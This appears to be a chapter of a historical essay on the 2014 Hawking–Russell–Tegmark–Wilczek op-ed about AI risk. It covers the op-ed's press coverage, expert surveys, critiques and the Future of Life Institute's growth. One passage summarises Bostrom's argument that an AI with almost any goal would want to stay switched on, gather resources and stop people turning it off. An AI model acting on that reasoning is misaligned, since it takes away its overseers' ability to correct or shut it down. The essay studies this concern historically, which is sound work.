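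Readers also criticized the content. One, who was already worried about AI, said the op-ed had too little argument to have changed their mind. Another replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and asked what more could fit into six paragraphs for readers who knew nothing about the subject. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether a friendly AI could hold off the aliens in the op-ed's comparison.

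### How four authors became one

On 1 May, The Independent named only Hawking in its headline. Below it, the paper ran his photograph and wrote in the caption that he "suggests we should take artificial intelligence more seriously". It credited "a group of leading scientists" in the line under the headline, but gave the other three names only in the notes at the end.

The next day Andrew Leonard wrote about the op-ed in Salon's *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014). He treated it as Hawking's own work, introducing a quotation with "He writes" and never mentioning a co-author. Leonard wrote that runaway AI was one of the oldest ideas in science fiction, and that the story was notable only because "the warning comes from Hawking".

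Other journalists did know that there were four authors. *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (Haynes, 2014), a story for the news agency UPI, named them all in its second paragraph. So did The Christian Post's *Artificial intelligence a bad idea whose time has come*, which linked to a news story with only Hawking in the headline. The robotics site Robohub carried the opening lines on 11 May under a title that named only Hawking, *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (Payne, 2014), though its readers might have been expected to care about Russell. Giant Freakin Robot's *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* credited Hawking most thoroughly, going through the op-ed almost line by line and attributing every line to him. The writer also explained that Hawking was "talking here about the Singularity" and added Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045, which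 was not in the op-ed.

Even the Oxford institute followed the newspapers in naming only Hawking. Its second notice, about The Independent's version, begins with the institute's own work and continues "Stephen Hawking warned", no longer mentioning the other three authors.

Hawking's fame explains most of this, since an editor with room for one name would naturally choose his. Russell's name was among the first to be dropped, even though he was the only one of the four whose job was AI.

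Press reports also changed the warning. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had written that *dismissing* highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake. Leonard reported that the worst mistake would be developing real AI, and in the headline The Christian Post linked to, Hawking warned that AI "could be worst mistake in history". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said the mistake would be to dismiss the film. Haynes came closer to the original, describing the mistake as dismissing "the threat" of AI.

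The op-ed called for research so that people could have the benefits of AI without the disasters, but a reader of Salon would have thought that Hawking wanted nobody to build AI. Russell had told GiveWell in February that AI experts tended to hear talk of risk as an attack on their field, and headlines like these must have reinforced that impression.

TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) makes a smaller change. Under the headline, it quotes the op-ed's closing appeal to readers but ends the quotation with "what we can do now to avoid the risks". The original wording is "to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". TheBlaze removed the mention of benefits without marking the cut, and it added the reference to robots in the headline.

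The best early story was *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design. It credited all four coauthors, covered autonomous weapons and economic dislocation, and then discussed Leonard's objections, which were more serious than his headline.

Leonard doubted the op-ed's claim that AI had an "increasingly mature theoretical foundation". He said self-driving cars came from cheap sensors and fast data-crunching, and that engineers had only become better at using brute force and pattern matching on problems that once seemed intractable. In his view, real machine intelligence was hardly closer than it had been twenty years before. He was right about the theory, which has mattered much less than the op-ed suggested, but wrong that machine intelligence was hardly closer, because progress came from pattern matching with far more data and computing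 power.

He also found the machines unthreatening because they were "still just doing what they're told to do". The writer at Electronic Design saw that this didn't make them safe, because a sufficiently complex system given a general instruction such as "maximize return on investment" might carry it out in ways nobody predicted or wanted. That is close to Russell's explanation of the danger, which the op-ed had omitted. The same writer speculated that a large enough network of logic gates might become self-aware, but the argument about instructions doesn't depend on that.

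### Did anyone care?

In May, James Hamblin of The Atlantic published "But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?". He thought most people didn't care about the scientists' warning. His own gut reaction was that he already had a hundred thousand things to be concerned about, and he asked, "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?" Symons quoted that line in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, a short item for the bioethics site BioEdge, and agreed that the op-ed had received only "modest attention", even though two major publications had run it.

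Mysterious Universe's *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Humanity’s Worst Mistake?* (2014) gives the opposite account, that when Hawking wrote about AI "the international press listened". Neither side offered figures. Both accounts may be right, because this one is about the press, while Hamblin was asking whether readers worried afterwards, and readers can easily enjoy a headline about Hawking and then forget it. Plenty of outlets, from Washington to Hyderabad, repeated the warning within a week, but repeating it took little effort. Salon, Electronic Design and Giant Freakin Robot all worked from the published text and interviewed nobody.

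Public radio did better, partly because it interviewed Russell. Science Friday broadcast its interviews with him and the neuroscientist Christof Koch on 9 May. Ten days later, The World published a write-up that introduced Russell as a co-author of the textbook and mentioned neither Hawking nor the op-ed. Most of the conversation was about the film's science, but Koch also said that AI might be "our final invention" within fifty to a hundred years.

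Russell compared AI research to nuclear physics. He said physicists had realised that too much of a chain reaction is an explosion and that they needed a controlled one, and AI researchers were starting to see that more intelligence isn't necessarily better. He added that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Nobody can check his report of private conversations, and he had an interest in believing it, but he was well placed to know.

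By June, Hawking's warning was familiar enough for a comedy show to joke about it. On 15 June he appeared on John Oliver's HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* and said that AI could be a real danger in the not too distant future, because it could improve its own design and outsmart everyone. When Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, Hawking replied that Oliver would lose.

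### The charge of borrowed authority

Leonard had joked that someone who understands black holes "needs to be taken seriously" about AI, and added, "Right?" The sociologist Vassilis Galanos later pursued the same suspicion in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), which uses the term "expanding experts" for people with undoubted expertise in one field who make public pronouncements about another.

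Galanos analysed documents using ideas from the sociology of expertise, which examines how people come to count as experts. Galanos arranged public statements about AI as an existential threat chronologically, from 2014 to 2018, then looked for traces of them in government policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that famous scientists and entrepreneurs had systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, that their statements had influenced policy documents, and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking and investigating the networks that link famous commentators to the new institutes for studying risk. The second recommendation seems reasonable, since at least three of the op-ed's authors were advising an institute they praised.

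In a later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) names Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Tegmark as the influential figures, and notes that proposals in 2016 for regulating AI and robotics often cited Hawking. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who complained that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many admitted to exaggerating a little when they needed funding, so leaving the debate to specialists wouldn't make it disinterested.

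A chronology can show that officials cited Hawking, but it is much harder to show that he changed what they did. He may have brought superintelligence to their attention, but a White House report on the future of AI, published in October 2016, discussed the subject and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy.

Russell's co-authorship is the obvious reply to this criticism of the op-ed. His textbook had taught AI to a large share of the people whom Galanos wanted to hear from, and The Independent printed that fact under the article. Yet Russell is missing from both the thesis's list of influential figures and Salon. The criticism therefore applies much more to the coverage than to the op-ed. By leaving Russell out, journalists made the warning look like the opinion of a celebrity physicist, which allowed critics to object that a physicist knew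 nothing about AI.

An argument's quality also doesn't depend on who makes it, but the op-ed contains little argument. Readers who couldn't judge for themselves whether machines would improve their own design had to rely mainly on the signatures. The physicists had authority on one step, the claim that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, but not on any forecast of what engineers would build or when.

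The charge has weakened with time. In a more recent talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos still describes Hawking and Musk as people with "little to no AI programming knowledge" who popularised doomsday scenarios. But Galanos now also has to discuss Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to develop neural networks and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

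### What AI researchers said when asked

In May 2015 Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, tried to move attention away from Hawking, Musk and Gates. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised a review by the blogger Scott Alexander of prominent researchers who had expressed concern. Alexander thought the sceptics and the believers were oddly close. In his account, both said that nobody should panic or ban research and that a few bright people should probably start on the problem, but the sceptics began with the first point and the believers with the second. He had chosen researchers because they had made strong statements, so his list showed that some experts were worried but not how common they were.

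Surveys are better for that, and they go back at least to 1973. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported that year. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

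Müller and Bostrom's own survey, which they carried out before the op-ed, asked about consequences as well as dates. They received 170 replies from 549 people in four groups. They asked respondents to suppose that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person will exist one day, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These are the average answers:

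| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 52% | 13% | 18% |

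The overall figure of 18% for catastrophe is misleading because two-thirds of the replies, and the highest estimates, came from the first two groups, which were drawn from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* rests on data that are "suspicious" in terms of expertise. Galanos may have meant this survey, since Bostrom collected it partly for the book. If so, the complaint is fair for the overall figure.

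That criticism is less fair for the most-cited authors. Most of them probably had no connection with Bostrom, and they still gave catastrophe an 8% chance on average. That average is fragile too, because only 29 people replied. If three had answered 80% and everyone else zero, the average would still be about 8%. People who answer a questionnaire about superintelligence may also be unusually interested in it.

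Later surveys covered many more researchers and reported medians, which a few extreme answers can't move much. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Grace led another survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and the median was again 5%. Some of them answered a different question, about the chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and so die out or permanently lose power. Their median was 10%. About 70% of the 2023 respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, up from roughly half in 2016.

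Researchers' forecasts aren't reliable either. When *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed people from Grace's first survey in 2019, the date by which they collectively gave machines a 50% chance of doing everything better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. They were also optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The 2023 answers are now old for this field, and opinion may have changed a lot since.

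These surveys show that leading AI researchers worried too, contrary to the suggestion that only outsiders did. In 2014 most of them probably expected AI to turn out well, but a good number thought there was some chance of disaster. The surveys don't establish that the risk is 5%, because nobody has a method for calculating it, but a 5% chance would be half a million times the limit of one in ten million that Huw Price proposed for a danger of this size.

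### Do such warnings distract from present harms?

Leonard ended by telling Hawking to "take a chill pill", since people seemed more likely to wreck civilisation by overheating the planet. That objection has become the most common complaint about talk of existential risk. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. Some years earlier, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies discrimination by AI systems, had written that she worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. Galanos quotes the passage in the thesis.

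Part of the complaint is that people who hear about extinction will care less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

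Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that tone and politics wouldn't differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

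Headlines about extinction led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms didn't fall. In the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

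One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many produces some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from no effect.

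This is good evidence against the psychological claim, at least for paid volunteers in the minutes after reading five headlines, but it is weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage. The headlines also didn't compete for attention, because each participant saw only one kind or none. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the space of one about a biased hiring program and keep readers from seeing it. Hoes was careful in the university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

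Some critics make a different claim, about governments. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI companies used future dangers to make current ones seem smaller while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. An experiment on the public can't test that. But AlgorithmWatch also says that as recently as 2021, the European Commission's documents didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. If that is right, seven years of warnings from Hawking and others had not led the Commission to drop present harms from its list.

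The op-ed is a poor example of distraction, because it raised autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before superintelligence. Leonard left both out of his article, then advised Hawking to worry about the mistakes "we’ve already made".

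## What followed from the op-ed?

By the end of January 2015, nine months after the op-ed, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller, Elon Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which barely existed when the op-ed named it, had $10 million to spend on research. In October 2015, the columnist David Pogue attributed much of this to Max Tegmark, writing in Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were all "responding to an initiative" by Tegmark.

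Pogue was mostly wrong. The op-ed's authors took part in many of the later events, and its wording reappeared in a few of them. But only the dates connect the op-ed with Bostrom's book or Musk's first warnings.

### The launch at MIT

The op-ed's most direct consequences were small. Tegmark joined a discussion on HuffPost Live, the Huffington Post's video channel, about how to prepare for AI "before it's too late". Asaro reproduces the introduction to the discussion in *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster*. The introduction took the line about the biggest event in human history from the op-ed and credited it to Hawking.

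FLI held its launch event at MIT on 24 May 2014, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, said the discussion was about how to "improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks", the op-ed's closing words. FLI gave each of the five speakers a topic, and three of the topics match the op-ed's three kinds of risk: near-term AI and autonomous weapons (Frank Wilczek), automation and inequality (Andrew McAfee), and long-term AI and "singularity scenarios" (Jaan Tallinn). The other two speakers were the Harvard geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, whom FLI included because it began with an interest in dangerous technology of all kinds.

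The op-ed can't have given anyone the idea for the Future of Life Institute, since that was already among the four institutes it named. Tegmark was probably preparing the op-ed and the institute at the same time.

### Bostrom, Musk and Gates

*Superintelligence* came out in July, but Bostrom had been showing people a manuscript since 2011. Unlike the op-ed, the book gave readers a reason to expect that a very capable machine would do harm. Bostrom told his publisher, Oxford University Press (2014), that most of the final goals an AI might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the AI were capable enough to achieve them fully.

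Brundage (2015) explains the two claims behind this in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want nothing except to count the blades of grass in a yard. The second, which Bostrom calls the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and keep its goals unchanged, so even the grass-counting agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

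Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion, which the op-ed had not discussed. The rate at which a machine's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). If effort doubles, improvement becomes a third faster when difficulty rises by half, but a third slower when difficulty triples. Bostrom took a fast takeoff seriously because a machine that does its own research adds to the effort each time it improves.

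Brundage thought the book had not settled the matter, and he cited three critics. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, which people improve in different places, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later became one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI, suspected that AI might run into a "wall" of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales aren't superintelligent despite their large brains.

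Musk was already worried about AI before he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In June he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to keep an eye on what they were doing. In early August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. Gates said the following January that he agreed with Musk "and some others", and also recommended the book. Neither Musk nor Gates seems to have been responding to Tegmark.

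### Hawking's BBC interview

Hawking was Tegmark's co-author and an adviser to FLI, but his most famous remark about AI came from a question about his speech software. Engineers from the British company Swiftkey had helped upgrade the software so that it learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The interviewer explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that this work had led him to ask about AI.

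In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", and that people couldn't compete because biological evolution is slow. This went further than the op-ed, which had called an explosive transition possible but said nothing about its rate. Hawking offered no argument that each redesign would come faster than the last, which is the claim that needs proving.

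Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, told the news agency AFP that Hawking's warning was "over the top" because no data supported the idea of machines developing on their own. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, collected other replies for AFP. Tony Cohn of Leeds University said that full AI would certainly not come in his lifetime, because machines lacked common sense and coped badly with noisy, cluttered places. His argument is about timing and doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Allan Tucker of Brunel University said that machines lacked the drive to survive that evolution had given people, and that this drive would be very hard to build in. Bostrom's second thesis is a good answer to him, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to survive until it achieves that goal.

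Other specialists were more sympathetic. Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, welcomed the warning but advised taking any claim that full AI was imminent "with a big pinch of salt". David Dowe, writing for The Conversation, shared Hawking's concern and noted that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had raised it in a 1967 paper. Solomonoff expected researchers to go from no experience of serious machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine in "a month or so", and he wanted people to think about the dangers well before then.

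The reply of Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, shows that dividing researchers into pessimists and optimists was misleading. The BBC used a video in which he introduced AI, and Imperial's notice, by Ingram, presented him as one of many academics less pessimistic than Hawking. But at the time Shanahan was helping to organise FLI's first conference on AI's dangers and benefits, and a month later he sat on its panel about the intelligence explosion.

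Journalists at the time mostly linked Hawking's interview to Musk. CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'* noted that it came soon after Musk's October remarks. The French bioethics site Gènéthique made the same connection in *Hawking* (2014), but also reminded readers that Hawking and others had already issued a warning in May.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre (CSER) supported it, and the organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers economics, law and the timing of human-level AI, and includes a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the AI researcher Bart Selman gave the session's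 talks. Its panel included Shanahan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Vernor Vinge, who had given his talk on the singularity in 1993.

The organising committee mattered as much as the speakers. It included Tegmark, Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, whose absence from the op-ed's signatories one forum commenter had noted. Selman and Eric Horvitz, also on the committee, had led the professional panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion a few years earlier. About 80 people came. Tegmark told the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention* that Tegmark thought people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

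On 11 January FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It is the later document closest to the op-ed, since Russell drafted it and reused the claim about civilisation and human intelligence. The op-ed raised the hope of ending war, disease and poverty, whereas the letter mentions only disease and poverty, which is a sensible correction. The letter also leaves out superintelligence and extinction, which probably made it easier for researchers to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the signatories as leaders from universities and industry and experts in law, economics and risk. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0*, as quoted by SuperSummary, that he had wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working".

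Within days, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift and a 22 January opening date for applications. FLI received hundreds of applications, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, partly with money from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. The whole field had spent less than $2 million in 2014.

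The money paid for a wide range of work:

- teams at Berkeley and Oxford studied how machines could learn what people want by watching them
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that could explain their decisions
- Heather Roff studied how to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values

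The largest grant, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom for research on AI policy. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute had been helping FLI evaluate proposals. This was awkward because the institute was also about to receive money, even if nobody judged their own application. At least the programme supported many researchers outside the four institutes, which the op-ed had said was needed.

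### What the authors did next

Russell did the most to turn the warning into a research programme. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller grants from FLI and others. Its main idea, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them, is also the basis of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. He thought that AI ought to support moments like that one, which nobody could write down as an objective. The evening could have been early or late in 2014, so the idea may be older than the op-ed.

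*Human Compatible* also compares humans to gorillas, whose future now depends on what people allow them. The NZ Herald quotes Russell saying "we do not want to be in a similar situation" with superintelligent machines. The gorilla comparison fits AI better than the op-ed's alien comparison in one respect, because the gorillas' ancestors gave rise, though not by choice, to the species that overtook them.

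Hawking kept using the op-ed's words for the rest of his life. In October 2016, at the opening of a Cambridge centre for research on AI, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity, and that creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation and might be the last. In Lisbon in November 2017, he said instead that AI could be the biggest event or "the worst". That year he also endorsed the book *Life 3.0*. His endorsement, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Life 3.0* reproduces, begins "All of us—not only scientists, industrialists and generals", as does the last sentence of the op-ed in the Huffington Post version.

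Hawking died in March 2018. His *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published that October, repeats whole sentences from the op-ed almost unchanged. It calls dismissing intelligent machines potentially "our worst mistake ever", says that success would be the biggest event in human history, and repeats the analogy of a text message from aliens. Colleagues and family finished the book after his death, so he may not have chosen every passage himself. Many more people have probably read Russell's lines about the biggest event in this book, which has only Hawking's name on the cover, than in the op-ed.

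Wilczek has said less about AI than the others, and his early comments were closer to his topic at the MIT launch. Answering Edge's annual question for 2015, he wrote that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion" but of a human culture whose values it reflects. This seems at odds with the op-ed he had signed a few months earlier, which compared the arrival of AI to that of aliens. Autonomous military systems alarmed him most. Their designers would want them to be alert to threats and good at fighting, qualities that would turn into paranoia and aggression if they went slightly wrong.

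Tegmark moved from asking for research to asking for laws. In July 2015 FLI published a letter against autonomous weapons, which Hawking and Musk signed. At the end of that year the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, nominated people it called AI alarmists for its annual Luddite award. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied that managing the effects of a powerful technology was "not Luddism, but common sense". In 2017 Russell and FLI made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small drones that hunt down and kill people.

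In March 2023 FLI called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed, along with more than 30,000 others, but no laboratory paused. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Russell signed that too, but said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Salon had wrongly reported in 2014 that the op-ed called the development of real AI a mistake, but by 2025 two of its authors had come much closer to that position.

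Russell and Tegmark have not softened their views since. Russell told AFP at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI companies were in an arms race that could end in human extinction, and that governments should stop the race. That month Tegmark responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by saying that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". A profile in The Wall Street Journal (2026) described him as a physicist who had appealed to both the pope and Musk about AI. In September FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN weapons conference in November.

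FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. The op-ed itself named three older institutes, although of these only MIRI had been set up to work on AI.

### What would have happened anyway?

Hawking would probably have warned about AI even without the op-ed. In 2001 he told the German magazine *Focus* that computers might develop intelligence and take over the world, and suggested improving people through genetic engineering so they could keep up. His remark to the BBC about slow biological evolution is closer to that interview than to anything in the op-ed. But the op-ed gave him phrases he used for years, and may have made the BBC more likely to put his answer in a headline.

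The Puerto Rico conference would probably have happened too. Tegmark had co-founded an institute with Tallinn, who could pay for a meeting, and Tegmark and Russell already advised the same centre in Cambridge. The conference was also a larger, shorter version of the researchers' retreat Russell had suggested to GiveWell before the op-ed. GiveWell's research into new causes later became Open Philanthropy, the main funder of Russell's centre, so that funder had been in touch with him since before the op-ed.

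Developments in AI were giving researchers a stronger reason to listen than any newspaper article could. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about half a billion dollars, and had agreed to set up an ethics board. Khatchadourian recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe what is in a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio attended the Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI in January 2015.

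The op-ed probably affected Russell most, who wrote that it had left him "publicly committed". But he had already put the question to colleagues in Beijing and pensioners in Dulwich, and in November 2014 he published a clearer account of the danger on Edge. Even without the op-ed, he would most likely have taken the same position publicly within the year, though with far fewer readers than he had alongside Hawking.

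## Did singularity talk give way to AI risk talk in 2014?

The op-ed probably caused little of what followed, but it and *Transcendence* could still mark a change in the public conversation, since historians often date a change by an event that didn't cause it. The claim is that in April 2014 people stopped talking about the singularity as a coming transformation and started talking about AI as a danger to study and reduce.

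If singularity talk gave way to AI risk talk, the first should have shrunk as the second grew. More warnings about AI wouldn't be enough to show this, because people can take up a new subject without dropping the old one. The change should appear in the words people used, who was speaking and which institutions led. The tone should have moved from predicting the future to taking precautions against it. These changes should have come soon after April 2014, and faster than they were already happening.

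### Words

The op-ed mentions the singularity only once and risk several times, which fits well with singularity talk giving way to AI risk talk. But the claim is about the public, and wording chosen by four authors may not reflect how the public talked.

The best direct evidence about the public comes from Twitter. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used tweets from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to connect AI with risk. They applied a 1980s theory called the social amplification of risk, which holds that how large a danger seems depends on who passes on the news and how. A minor accident can alarm a whole country if experts and newspapers keep returning to it, and that alarm can then lead to new laws or, in AI's case, new institutes.

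Neri and Cozman found that people who associated AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced its popularity to experts who had taken a public position, not to any disaster.

That timing counts against April as the turning point. The op-ed came out in the second quarter, while Musk's remark about humanity's biggest existential threat and Hawking's BBC interview came in the fourth. "After the fourth quarter" could mean December or the following January, but neither is close to April. Even if ideas take time to spread, a newspaper article should not need more than five months to get noticed on Twitter.

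The Twitter study can't fully answer the question because it tracks the link between AI and risk, which gives little evidence of whether people were talking less about the singularity. Twitter also grew from a tiny site in 2007 to hundreds of millions of users by 2018, so the people tweeting changed along with the subject. Dread wasn't the usual mood in tweets about AI. *Tweeting AI* (2018) found that these tweets were more positive than the average tweet, and that the general public was more positive about AI than experts were.

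*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers a longer period and measures the singularity separately. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark whether it really concerned AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears it expressed. Their list had separate categories for "loss of control", a good singularity, a bad singularity, and good and bad ways of merging with machines.

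The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Coverage of AI overall had started to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the op-ed. Fast and Horvitz weren't sure why, but they suggested the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the panel on AI's long-term future, which Horvitz had helped lead. A 2009 article they quote described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to "loss of human control".

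They mention neither kind of singularity in their account of the clearest trends, but they report that hopeful references to people merging with AI, Kurzweil's main theme, became more common over the same period. If risk talk had been replacing singularity talk, those references should have become rarer.

Another of their results looks more like singularity talk giving way to risk talk. They listed subject keywords that the newspaper attached to AI articles unusually often. The sample for 2000 to 2004 includes "nanotechnology" and "longevity", two of Kurzweil's favourite topics, while the sample for 2010 to 2015 includes "doomsday". But a keyword could make the list with only two articles about AI, so this is weak evidence.

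Mentions of the fear of losing control are also few. The readers found 231 in thirty years, about eight a year, so a single worried columnist could noticeably shift a year's figure. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear. They also found a similar rise on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to one newspaper. But their newspaper figures are yearly, so they can't be used to distinguish April 2014 from December.

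Percentages are also a poor test of whether one subject replaced another. Suppose a newspaper ran 10 articles on AI in one year, 4 of which mentioned the singularity, and 100 a few years later, 10 of which mentioned it. The singularity's share would have fallen from 40% to 10%, even though the number of articles mentioning it had more than doubled.

In the Google Books Ngram Viewer, "superintelligence" stays rare until about 2014 and then rises sharply, even though a book called *Artificial Superintelligence* had come out in 1999. The op-ed hardly used the word, and Bostrom's book is the obvious explanation for the rise. *Using Google Ngram Viewer for Scientific Referencing and History of Science* (2015) explains that the tool matches exact spelling, including capital letters, and adjusts for the number of books published each year. It therefore counts "superintelligent", the word in the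 Huffington Post's headline, separately. The tool is almost useless for "singularity", because it can't distinguish Vinge's meaning from the ones that mathematicians and physicists use. Books take a long time to write and print, so a rise in 2014 partly reflects what authors were thinking a year or two earlier.

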